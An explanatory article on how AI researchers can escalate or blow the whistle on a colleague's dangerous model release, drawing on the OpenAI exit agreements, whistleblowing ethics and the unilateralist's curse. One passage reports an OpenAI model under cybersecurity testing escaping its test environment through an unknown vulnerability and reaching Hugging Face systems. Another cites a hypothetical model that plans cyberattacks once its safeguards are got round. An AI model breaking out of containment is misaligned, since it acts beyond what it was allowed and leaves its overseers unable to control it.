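# When AI researchers believe a colleague's release endangers the public: internal escalation and whistleblowing

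## What can a researcher do who thinks a release is dangerous?

Internal escalation and whistleblowing are the two main ways someone who works on artificial intelligence (AI) can try to stop, delay or change a release they believe endangers the public. Escalation means taking the concern to people in the organisation with more authority over the release, up to the board of directors. Whistleblowing is when a current or former insider discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Both practices are decades older than modern AI, and much of the research on them developed from cases of overcharging, waste and unsafe plants. They became a public issue in AI in 2024, when it emerged that people leaving OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, risked losing their shares unless they gave up the right to criticise it.

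A hypothetical case, the ten-day example, illustrates the choices. A researcher at a mid-sized AI company learns that a teammate will publish a new model's weights in ten days. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The model passed the company's standard safety tests, but its training data included a large collection of virology papers, and nobody has tested how much practical help it would give someone trying to grow a dangerous virus. The researcher fears it would help a lot and that many people could die. The teammate thinks the model is too small to matter and has the manager's approval. The company's written safety policy calls for a biology test on "significant" models but doesn't define the word. Neither the researcher nor the teammate knows of a law that forbids the publication.

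### What counts as a release

A release is any step that makes an AI system, its weights or a method available to people or networks beyond the team that built it. Releases vary widely, most of all in whether anyone can reverse them.

In an ordinary product launch, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests. If something goes wrong, it can restrict the model or switch it off, though it can't undo harm that users have already done. If the developer publishes the weights, deleting the download page doesn't remove the copies on other people's machines. A published method, such as a cheaper way to train a dangerous skill into a model, is equally hard to take back, although readers still need expertise and computing power to use it.

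People tend to forget that a model used only inside the company can affect the public without being released if it is connected to the internet. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a recent case in which an OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity tests broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The developer can stop such a model but cannot reverse what the model did on someone else's computers.

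None of this makes publishing weights improper. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) associates open models with benefits to innovation, competition, privacy and science, and with a greater risk of malicious use. Outside researchers can also inspect open weights more deeply, including for safety work. So the teammate in the ten-day example has a respectable case. But a warning about weights loses most of its value once they are published, unlike a warning about a product launch, which keeps some of its value the day after.

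### Whom to tell

The researcher has at least seven possible recipients. The table puts them in order of distance from the project.

| Recipient | What they could do before day ten | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The colleague | Postpone, or run the missing test | Has a stake in going ahead |
| A manager | Order a delay | Has already approved the release |
| The safety team | Run the test; in some companies, block the release | May lack time or authority |
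| The board | Overrule the executives | Usually relies on those executives for information |
| An outside evaluator | Test the model and give an independent opinion | Needs access and the company's permission |
| A regulator or legislator | Ask questions; order a halt where the law allows it | Few can act within ten days |
| The press | Put the matter before the public | Cannot test the model, and nobody can take a story back |

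An outside evaluator is a person or organisation, such as the non-profit METR, that tests or investigates a developer's models without being its employee. When a researcher takes a concern to one, information starts to leave the company. With each step further outside, the people hearing the concern are more independent of those who want the release, but they have less context and the information is harder to keep confidential.

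Raising a concern internally before taking it outside seems like common sense, but it is also a policy preference. *Whistleblowing and Democratic Values* (2011) describes how American activists in the 1970s held that society has a right to know about anyone who puts it at risk, and attacked organisational secrecy as such. During the 1990s, policy makers in some countries settled on encouraging people to raise concerns internally first, so that organisations could fix malpractice without a scandal and the law could protect the person who spoke up.

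Most people probably weigh whether a report will get something done before they weigh distance, though. *Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 article by the management scholars Near and Miceli, cites a US Merit Systems Protection Board survey of 12,000 randomly selected federal employees, 65% of whom responded. About 80% of the respondents put the prospect of getting something done among their two most important motives for reporting, and about 40% chose protection from retaliation. These are the stated motives of government staff more than forty years ago, but they suggest that it is useful for the researcher to ask, for each row in the table, whether that recipient can hold the release.

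### Escalation, whistleblowing, protected disclosure, leak

People use these words loosely, and companies and courts treat the acts behind them very differently.

Studies of whistleblowing most often use Near and Miceli's definition, in which a whistleblower is a current or former member of an organisation who discloses "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under the employer's control to people or bodies that may be able to act on them. Near and Miceli add that a whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice and so must rely on someone who has it.

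Under this definition, a memo to the company's own board can be whistleblowing, but not everyone accepts that. Near and Miceli describe one camp that counts only complaints that leave the organisation, and another that counts any complaint to someone other than, or in addition to, the immediate supervisor. The book chapter *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* cites a narrower definition, which requires an insider to release non-public information outside normal channels as a moral protest. In the ten-day example, a note to the manager is ordinary escalation, while a memo to the board is escalation that some scholars would also call whistleblowing. A letter to a regulator is whistleblowing under nearly any definition, provided its subject qualifies.

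A protected disclosure is one for which the law forbids retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, harassment or other harm done to someone because they raised a concern. Protection depends on the content, the recipient and what the discloser believed, and the conditions vary from place to place. A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, whatever its motive. A disclosure can be both protected and a leak. If the researcher sends the internal test plan to a regulator without permission, the company may well call it a leak, but the law may still protect it.

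### Why AI fits the older models badly

Near and Miceli open with an employee who tells the press that managers refuse to correct flaws in a nuclear power station. Like the researcher in the ten-day example, the employee is warning about harm that may never happen. But an inspector can examine the flaw and compare it with a written standard, while the researcher has much less to show an inspector.

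The release may be lawful. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a harsher hypothetical. A company's routine safety test shows that, with a little effort to get round its safeguards, its new model will plan and execute cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds protections that its own staff think anyone could evade, misrepresents the test results in public and releases the model. Even then, Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law, and in the ten-day example nobody has lied. Bommasani and colleagues also point out that a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may violate no existing law.

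The 1985 definition covers "immoral or illegitimate" acts as well as illegal ones. But Near and Miceli consider an activity legitimate when the organisation's members and society accept it as appropriate, and they exclude people who merely suggest improvements to legitimate actions they dislike. Plenty of respectable organisations publish weights. Whether the researcher is reporting wrongdoing or is on the losing side of an argument about risk therefore depends largely on the skipped test. If the safety policy plainly required the test, there is a breach to report, but if the word "significant" in the policy could mean anything, there is mostly a disagreement, however high the stakes.

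According to Near and Miceli, observers are more likely to judge an activity wrongful when the evidence is unambiguous. Here the evidence is that a test was not run, and that test might have found no problem. Later events may not settle the matter either. If a researcher correctly estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in twenty, nothing will happen nineteen times out of twenty, and colleagues will remember the warning as a false alarm.

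The teammate may also be acting in good faith, and may be right. Near and Miceli allow for this in the organisation's case, noting that the two sides of a dispute can differ because one has more information or applies different decision rules. Perhaps the teammate has seen test results on a sister model that the researcher hasn't. Whistleblowing terms such as "wrongdoer" and "witness" fit poorly when both people want the model to be safe.

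Finally, few outsiders can check the researcher's claim. Bullock and Arnold observe that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones with the information and expertise to identify its risks. Outside evaluators could supply some of this knowledge, but Bommasani and colleagues report that developers' terms of service often prohibit independent safety research, under threat of a ban or legal action. A journalist or official who hears from the researcher must therefore either take the warning on trust or ask for confidential material. If the warning concerns a virus, the details that would convince a sceptic may be too dangerous to share.

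### The OpenAI exit agreements

Much of today's debate goes back to a dispute at OpenAI in the spring of 2024 over terms the company has since withdrawn.

In May of that year, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees for a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise a company even with public facts. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement, as saying that it forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives and that even acknowledging its existence was a violation. The agreement had force because OpenAI threatened to take back vested equity, the stake in the company that an employee has already earned. A California employment lawyer whom Vox consulted, and whom Business Insider quotes, called this threat "egregious and unusual".

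Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign the company's paperwork. In a statement that *OpenAI 8 the right to warn* reproduces, he wrote that the paperwork and his exchanges with the company made it clear that he would lose his equity within 60 days if he didn't sign. He told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical, and the company accepted his decision. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* and Sayidali and colleagues both put the equity at about $2 million. Before the company changed course, Kokotajlo guessed, in a thread that simeon_c began on the forum LessWrong, that the equity would have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He also said that he was not entirely free to speak, because he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had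 accepted on joining.

OpenAI retreated on 23 May 2024 in a memo to former staff. According to NBC Los Angeles, the memo said that the company had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not the person had signed an exit agreement. OpenAI also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, except where the promise was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore refers to "a majority" of past employees, and quotes an apology from Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published incorporation papers for the company that handles OpenAI's equity. They contained sweeping powers over that equity, and Business Insider notes that Altman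 had signed them in April 2023. His signature made his account harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he had read or remembered the passages.

OpenAI kept its ordinary confidentiality rules, and its promise did not bind other developers. Bullock and Arnold stress that the law that let OpenAI propose such terms did not change. Equity also still matters. Sayidali and colleagues point out that staff at private AI companies can often sell their shares only in sales the company controls. They see a continuing pattern in OpenAI's 2026 dismissal of a safety executive who had objected to a launch, though OpenAI denies that the two were linked. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, he made a point of telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his equity vested.

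### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's retreat, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI; the other two, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, came from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names and six did not, and all four who were then at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law falls short because it "focus[es] on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four things:

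- no agreements that bar criticism over risk, and no use of vested equity to punish it
- a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation
- a culture in which staff may raise such concerns openly, in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

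Nanda, one of the signatories, wrote that he had nothing he wanted to warn about at his current or former employers. He said he signed because he thought every leading laboratory should guarantee the right to warn. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

The fourth request drew the sharpest criticism. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first, but they wanted staff to be free to go public until then. Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied in a post that *OpenAI 8 the right to warn* also reproduces. He wrote that disclosing a laboratory's confidential information can be dangerous in itself, and that the request would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose it on their own judgement. He predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety staff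 to sensitive meetings. He preferred a narrower right to discuss risk without disclosing confidential material.

Both positions have problems in the ten-day example. Under the letter's terms, the researcher would have to decide by day nine whether an internal process had failed or was just slow. Under Achiam's position, the researcher could speak about the dangers of open models in general but could not disclose the crucial fact that this model is about to be released without the test.

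## How sure should a researcher be before acting alone?

Long before the dispute at OpenAI, business ethicists were arguing about when an employee may take a safety concern to the public. Most assume that employees owe their firm some loyalty, so going public needs a justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, some philosophers reject this assumption because they see a job as simply an exchange of labour for money. But even an employee who owes the company no loyalty could be wrong about the danger, and a mistaken disclosure can also hurt people.

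### De George's conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed the best-known test, which Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes. De George offers it as a rule of thumb for engineers and other workers in large corporations. They may go public about the safety of a product if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm
2. they have told their superiors about their concerns
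3. having got no satisfaction there, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

They have a duty to go public only if two more things are true:

4. they have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer
5. they have strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

The last condition is partly for the employee's sake. Colleagues often treat whistleblowers badly, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, De George doesn't think anyone has to accept such treatment for an attempt that will probably fail.

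In the ten-day example, the third condition could delay the researcher too long. If the manager, the safety team and the chief executive each take three days to answer, the researcher reaches the board on day nine, and anyone who wants the release to go ahead can get it by answering slowly. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives a softer version of De George's list, in which the employee need only use as many internal procedures "as the danger to others and her own safety make reasonable". This seems the better rule when nobody can undo the release. It would let the researcher write to the safety team and the chief executive on the same day, ask both for an answer by day six, and treat silence as a refusal.

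The researcher also lacks most of what the last two conditions require. A skipped test isn't documented evidence of danger. A news story might delay the release, or it might only lead people who would misuse the model to download it. So De George's test would at most allow the researcher to go public, not require it. Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering Case Study Part 7* criticises the demand for likely success as very conservative. It argues that if a nuclear plant were almost certain to melt down, an engineer ought to risk their job for even a chance of preventing it.

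Oddly, none of the first three conditions mentions evidence. The first requires that the product *will* do serious harm, which the researcher cannot know. Taken literally, the conditions would let someone who guesses right go public, but not someone with excellent evidence who turns out to be wrong. *Ethics and the organizational person* finds a different and serious logical problem in De George's argument but defends its spirit, because such questions rarely have a complete set of necessary and sufficient conditions. That seems right. The list helps a researcher spot what is missing from a case, but it doesn't specify how probable the harm has to be.

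### Davis's complicity theory

The philosopher Michael Davis thinks that theories of whistleblowing based on preventing harm don't describe real whistleblowers well. He names three mismatches, the paradoxes of burden, missing harm and failure. Whistleblowers often sacrifice far more than we normally expect people to sacrifice for strangers. Some of them reveal wrongs that threaten no further serious harm. And many don't prevent any harm. One of his main cases is Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who testified to a presidential commission after the space shuttle *Challenger* had exploded, too late to save the crew. De George's defenders reply that Davis has misread both the theory and the cases.

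Davis's alternative bases the duty to speak out on the employee's own part in the wrong. He observes, in a passage that Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes, that whistleblowers "are generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal". On his account, an employee must speak out if she believes that her firm is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows. Because this duty falls on people who helped, it answers the complaint, which Santa Clara University also raises, that it's unfair to make an engineer who didn't cause a danger sacrifice so much to remove it.

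Under Davis's theory, whether the researcher in the ten-day example has a duty to speak out depends on what the researcher did. If the researcher prepared the virology papers for training, staying silent could mean helping to cause the harm. If the researcher only heard about the release over lunch, there is no duty, even if thousands of lives are at stake, which is hard to accept. The duty also requires serious wrongdoing, and the teammate may have made an honest mistake about a lawful release. But the researcher doesn't have to show that speaking out would work.

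The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that Davis's account covers only current insiders and so leaves out Edward Snowden and the tobacco industry's Jeffrey Wigand, whom most people would call whistleblowers. It would leave out Daniel Kokotajlo too, once he had resigned from OpenAI.

### The unilateralist's curse

De George and Davis both ask what one employee should do with what she knows. The problem changes if several people know the same thing and any of them could act on it.

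Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want to do good. Each can take some action alone, and will do so if she thinks it would do more good than harm. Each member's estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but it takes only one person to act, so whether the group acts depends on the highest estimate. The group therefore acts more often than it should, even though nobody in it is selfish or biased. They call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, as Armstrong (2016) puts it in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*.

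The mathematics is short. Let V* be the true value of the action, and let each person's estimate be V* plus a random error. F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, so F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x. If the action is harmful, V* is negative, and a person will wrongly see it as good when her error is larger than −V*. The chance of that is

p = 1 − F(−V*)

and if N people judge independently, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is

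P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action beneficial. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

Suppose five researchers know about the missing biology test, and giving the story to the press would do more harm than good. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it would do more good. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one goes to the press is about 41%. With 20 researchers, it's about 88%.

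These figures assume that the five judge independently, but colleagues seldom do, because they read the same memos and eat lunch together. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas accept in their earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), that real people are likely to have overlapping information, and that including this would make the model far more complex. The middle column of percentages below shows the effect in a crude version of the model. It assumes that half the time the whole group adopts a single shared judgement, which is wrong 10% of the time, and that otherwise its members judge independently.

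| Researchers who know | Always independent | Shared judgement half the time | Always one shared judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 10% |

When researchers' judgments are correlated, a mistaken disclosure is less likely, even though no individual judges any better, but agreement is also less informative. Suppose each of five researchers has a 10% chance of wrongly favoring disclosure. If they judge independently and any one of them can disclose alone, the chance of a mistaken disclosure is 41%. Following a majority vote reduces it to under 1%. If all five got their view from the same memo, the chance is 10% with or without a vote. A researcher who finds that four colleagues agree should therefore ask how many of them reached that view independently.

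The curse applies to disclosures that would do harm. If a disclosure would do good, it helps to have more people who can make it. When each of five researchers has a 10% chance of wrongly staying silent, all five stay silent only once in 100,000 cases. This assumes they decide independently, but fear of retaliation can keep all of them quiet at once. The researcher doesn't know which kind of disclosure this is, so the curse is a reason to trust one's own judgement a bit less, but it isn't evidence that this particular disclosure would be a mistake.

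### The same argument applies to the colleague

The unilateralist's curse applies at least as well to the person making a release as to would-be leakers, though people mostly bring it up as a warning to leakers. Bostrom and colleagues' first example is a team that has accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of the team think it too risky to publish, but one member mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

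The teammate in the ten-day example could be in that position. The manager's approval helps, since it means at least two people have considered the release, but it doesn't remove the problem. If ten companies could each publish a model like this one, publication would do net harm, and each company has an independent 10% chance of misjudging that, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will publish. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point about countries. If everyone defers to national law, the country with the most optimistic view of an action is the one most likely to allow it. They add that the curse is worse for actions nobody can undo, such as publishing weights.

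The curse also applies when any one person can block something that needs everybody's cooperation, as with the veto in the United Nations Security Council. The most pessimistic member then decides, and the mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. If a call to a journalist would be enough to kill the release, the researcher has this kind of veto and may be wrong to use it.

The argument is against letting any one person settle the matter, whether by publishing the weights or by leaking the story. It isn't by itself a reason to stay silent, because if the researcher says nothing, the decision stays with the teammate, who may be the most optimistic person involved.

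### Remedies, and the problem of secrecy

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should reduce how often they act alone by enough to cancel the bias. They discuss three ways to do this.

The simplest option is to share data and reasoning before anyone acts. In the ten-day example, this could settle the matter in an afternoon if the teammate has seen results from a sister model.

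A person can also correct for the curse on their own, by asking what the action would be worth if everyone else with the same choice had judged it less favourably. In one version of their model, where both the true values and the errors are normally distributed, a lone decision-maker should act on any estimate above zero. With two people the best threshold is 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four it is one standard deviation. They doubt that people can do this calculation reliably in real cases, where nobody can put the value of an action on a single scale. Still, as a rough rule, the more people who know what the researcher knows and have chosen not to act, the stronger the researcher's case needs to be.

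Under the last remedy, each person keeps their own beliefs but defers to the group, an institution or a vote on whether to act, following the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

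Internal escalation is itself a form of these remedies, which I think is the most useful thing the theory has to offer here.

A researcher needs very little certainty to send a memo to the safety team, because the memo adds one more judgement to consider and leaves the decision to someone else.

Consultation gets harder as secrecy increases. Bostrom and colleagues recognise that sharing the information may itself be the disputed act. If the company limits knowledge of the model to the project team, asking a university virologist whether the danger is real may already be a leak. The rules are stricter for classified government work. Boot argues in *Classified public whistleblowing* that disclosing classified information is wrong unless outweighed by other considerations, because it breaks a promise, violates the duties of a role and overrides the democratic allocation of power. Grave government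 wrongdoing can help outweigh these objections. The first two also apply to disclosing company secrets, but the third mostly doesn't, since no electorate gave an AI company its authority over the model.

Someone who cannot consult anyone can still imagine a vote among those able to act, and act only if a majority would agree. When the decision is whether to release a secret, Bostrom and colleagues suggest in their 2013 paper that the vote can include outsiders who don't know it, by imagining that they did and asking whether they would want it released in the real world, where it is still secret. But a worried researcher will tend to imagine worried voters. Bostrom and colleagues accept that people overestimate how far others agree with them, though they still expect the exercise to help somewhat.

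The hardest case for Bostrom and colleagues is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War. Most of his peers with the same clearance would presumably have voted against the leak, so the principle seems to imply that he should have kept quiet. One way to avoid that conclusion is to count the votes of the public too, many of whom might have favoured the leak. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that it's unclear whether following the principle would have done good overall in the past, because so much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, bases its argument on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues respond to the historical evidence by arguing that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have done good in the past only because it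 offset excessive deference to authority.

That answer matters for AI companies, where staff may still be under strong pressure to stay silent. Those who could lose their job, or whose shares depend on the company's goodwill, have reasons to hold back that are unrelated to whether disclosure would help. If those reasons already keep people quiet, telling them to conform more could make things worse.

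### Three things a researcher can check

A researcher can replace some of this theory with facts, and three questions are worth separating because people often run them together.

The researcher has inferred the dangerous capability from the training data, so it may not be real. A model can be trained on many virology papers and still be little help to someone in a laboratory. The best evidence would be the result of the missing test, run by people with the authority and expertise to run it safely. Failing that, results from a similar model would help, as would the opinion of a colleague who knows virology and is already cleared for the project. An improvised experiment at home would be dangerous and a poor substitute for the test.

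Even if the model is capable, its release may add little to what a malicious person could already get from existing models, papers and search tools. Stopping the release prevents little harm if a stronger model has been free to download for months, but the case for delay is much stronger if this model would be the first to give a certain kind of help. The teammate who calls the model "too small to matter" could mean that it isn't capable or that it adds little to what is available, and the researcher can ask which.

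The answer also depends on whether someone with authority already knows about the virology papers. The manager who approved the release may not have known about them. If so, the researcher has new information, and passing it on is an ordinary part of the job. But if the head of safety knows about the papers, has seen other results and decided that the test was unnecessary, the researcher is mostly offering a second opinion. In the formula for the curse, N should count only the people who know the relevant facts and could act on them, because colleagues who have never heard of the papers haven't decided against disclosure.

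### False alarms and missed ones

Suppose the researcher has checked what can be checked and still thinks there's a one-in-twenty chance that the release would be catastrophic. Whether that is enough depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability of danger, C the cost of a false alarm and H the harm from a missed one. If a warning would certainly stop the release, then warning is worthwhile when

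p × H > (1 − p) × C.

If there is a one-in-twenty chance that the researcher is right about the danger, acting alone makes sense only if the harm it could prevent is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If the warning has only a one-in-ten chance of stopping the release, that harm has to be more than 190 times as bad.

A one-in-twenty chance of real danger is ample reason for an internal warning, and one in a thousand might be enough. An internal false alarm takes some of the safety team's time and perhaps delays the release by a week, while a missed danger could kill many people. A false alarm in the press does much more harm. It can damage the teammate's reputation, expose confidential work and delay a model that other scientists would have put to good use. It also makes the next warning less believable, and may lead product teams to shut out safety staff, as Joshua Achiam predicted.

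If the company were keeping the weights on its own servers, a late warning would still be of some use, so a researcher with the same doubts could reasonably wait for the board.

The formula can justify almost anything if H is large enough. A researcher who imagines a million deaths can defend a leak at odds of one in ten thousand, and the teammate can use the same arithmetic to defend publishing at once because the model might speed up a vaccine. Both would be relying on the numbers they are least able to estimate. This matters far more for a leak than for easy, reversible steps such as asking for the test. Before leaking, the researcher should want at least one informed person, who reached their view independently, to find the estimate plausible. If no one inside has answered by day eight, a researcher who puts the odds at one in twenty has a decent case for approaching a regulator, who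 can question the company without publishing anything, and a much weaker case for calling a journalist.

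## Should the first approach be an email or a conversation in person?

The teammate in the ten-day example probably knows better than anyone why nobody ran the biology test, and the researcher can reach them on day one. The researcher could write a private email, talk to the teammate in person, or send a message and copy in the manager. In the table below, experiments support the entries on changing the colleague's mind, but the other entries are mostly judgement.

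| | Private email | Conversation in person | Message copied to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to send, but a reply may take days | Same day, if both are at work | Minutes to send, and probably a quicker reply |
| Chance of changing the colleague's mind | Lower than the writer tends to expect | Probably the best of the three | The manager can order a delay, but the colleague may dig in |
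| Chance of learning a missing fact | Fair; the colleague can attach results but may answer only what the email asks | Good; the researcher can ask follow-up questions | Fair; the manager may know more, but both may be guarded |
| Record left | A dated text | None, unless someone writes it down | A dated text that also shows what the manager knew |
| Who else may read it | Anyone the colleague forwards it to, and security staff if the company monitors messages | Nobody, though either person can repeat it | The same people as for an email, and anyone the manager tells |

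For most disagreements like this one, the best first approach is probably a conversation followed the same day by a short email that records it. The conversation gives the teammate a chance to explain, and the email makes it harder for either person to misremember what they agreed.

### How people misjudge their own emails

People who ask for something by email tend to overestimate how often they will get it. In *Ask in Person* (Roghanizad and Bohns, 2016), 45 students each asked ten strangers to fill in a questionnaire. Some approached people on campus, and the others emailed addresses from the university directory with a very similar script. Both groups expected a little over five of the ten to agree. On average, 7.15 agreed in person and 0.21 agreed by email. The email group was smaller because the university's ethics board stopped that part of the study early over concerns that students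 were spamming each other.

In Roghanizad and Bohns's second experiment, 60 students each asked seven people to correct the grammar in a document without pay. These people had already agreed to fill in a questionnaire for a dollar. Students who asked in person expected 4.4 of the seven to say yes, and 5.4 did. Those who emailed expected 4.1, and 2.4 did. The email figure is a bit uncertain, because only 44 of the 210 people emailed completed the paid questionnaire, and the researchers simulated a full sample by drawing repeatedly from those 44. Recipients also trusted the person asking less by email than in person, which the students had not predicted.

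In these experiments, students asked strangers for small favours. People ignore a stranger's email for reasons that hardly apply to a teammate, so the large gap in the first experiment would surely shrink inside a research team. Roghanizad and Bohns point out that people find it uncomfortable to refuse someone face to face. That discomfort helps if you want questionnaires filled in, but a teammate who agrees to a delay out of embarrassment may change their mind by the evening.

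Roghanizad and Bohns returned to the question in 2022, in experiments that Toronto Metropolitan University summarises. People again underestimated how much better it is to ask in person than through any other channel. They also underestimated how much better richer channels, such as phone calls, are than email. A researcher in a different city from the teammate should therefore probably call.

Email writers are also poor judges of whether readers will understand their tone. In one of five experiments reported in *Egocentrism over E-Mail* (Kruger, Epley, Parker and Ng, 2005), participants sent each other sarcastic and serious statements by email or by voice. With either medium, senders expected to get their tone across about 78% of the time. Listeners recognised it about 73% of the time, but readers did so only 56% of the time, when guessing would have got them 50%. Kruger and colleagues attribute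 this to writers "hearing" the tone they intend and forgetting that the reader can't. An email that begins "I was surprised to see we're skipping the biology test" may sound like an accusation to the teammate even if it sounds mild to the researcher who wrote it.

Being friends with the colleague may not help much. *The closeness-communication bias* (Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues, 2010) proposes that closeness can lead people to overestimate how well they communicate.

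The experiments by Roghanizad and Bohns and by Kruger and colleagues support talking first. But neither team studied a safety dispute between coworkers, so the results don't show how likely the teammate is to delay a release.

### Why people say nothing

Many people who notice a problem never raise it, either by email or in person. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), the management scholars James Detert and Amy Edmondson describe beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted, whatever their boss is like. Employees assume, for instance, that they need solid data or a ready solution before they raise a problem, that they shouldn't bypass or publicly embarrass a boss, and that speaking up will damage their career.

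The belief about data would be especially unhelpful in the ten-day example, because the researcher's complaint is that nobody has collected the data, and asking for a test doesn't require having its result. The belief about embarrassment has more merit. The manager has already approved the release, so a message copied to the manager suggests, in front of the teammate, that the approval was a mistake. Some managers would take that well, but copying the manager isn't a good way to find out whether this one would.

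Loyalty also keeps people quiet. Waytz, Dungan and Young found in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness-loyalty tradeoff* (2013) that people who valued fairness more highly relative to loyalty were more willing to report wrongdoing. Participants who had just written about the importance of fairness were also more willing to report than those who had written about loyalty. Much of this evidence concerns what people said they would do, which is easier than reporting a real colleague.

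A private conversation avoids much of this conflict, because the researcher treats the teammate fairly without informing on anyone. But the researcher may feel that the conversation was enough and take the concern no further.

### The gene-edited babies of 2018

The best-documented case of scientists who knew about a colleague's dangerous plan comes from biology. In November 2018 the public learned that He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, had edited the genes of human embryos and that twin girls had been born from them. He Jiankui had used the DNA-editing tool CRISPR to disable a gene that HIV uses to infect people. The experiment could have caused unintended genetic changes in the girls, who might pass them on to their own children, and simpler and safer ways to prevent HIV already existed.

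He Jiankui's publicist later listed about sixty people outside the study who knew or suspected what he was doing, including leading scientists in China and the United States (Cohen, 2019, *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’ behind the world’s first gene-edited babies*).

In August 2016, the Stanford bioengineer Stephen Quake learned that He Jiankui, whom he had once supervised, wanted to create gene-edited babies. In The New York Times' *Gene-Edited Babies*, Quake said he had told He Jiankui in person that it was "a terrible idea." When that had no effect, Quake advised him to get ethical approval and the parents' informed consent, and to edit genes only for a serious medical need. In June 2017, He Jiankui emailed Quake a document stating that a hospital ethics committee had approved the plan.

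Matthew Porteus, a Stanford paediatric oncologist who works on gene editing, objected more forcefully. He Jiankui visited him in January 2018 by Cohen's account, or February by Porteus's own, and told him he would now start editing embryos for pregnancies. Porteus spent about 40 minutes explaining why this was wrong. "I was berating him," he said in Xconomy's *JK Told Me He Was Planning This* (2018). He Jiankui sat in silence. Porteus assumed he had talked him out of it, and heard nothing more from him.

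In fact, the trial was well under way, and He Jiankui's team had already tried and failed to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. But the pregnancy that led to the twins had not begun. In early April, He Jiankui emailed several people that a woman was pregnant and that the transfer had taken place ten days earlier. So when Porteus objected, there were still at least a few weeks in which someone might have prevented the twins' conception.

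Two of the replies to the April emails are now public. Quake wrote, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" and added that he hoped the woman would carry to term. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate at the University of Massachusetts who advised He Jiankui's company, replied that he was glad for him but would "rather not be kept in the loop". Mello also told him that the work was putting the child's health at risk and that he didn't see the reason for it. The Associated Press obtained Mello's emails through a public records request, and its article *Chinese scientist told U.S. Nobelist about gene-edited babies* reports that he stayed on as a scientific adviser to the company.

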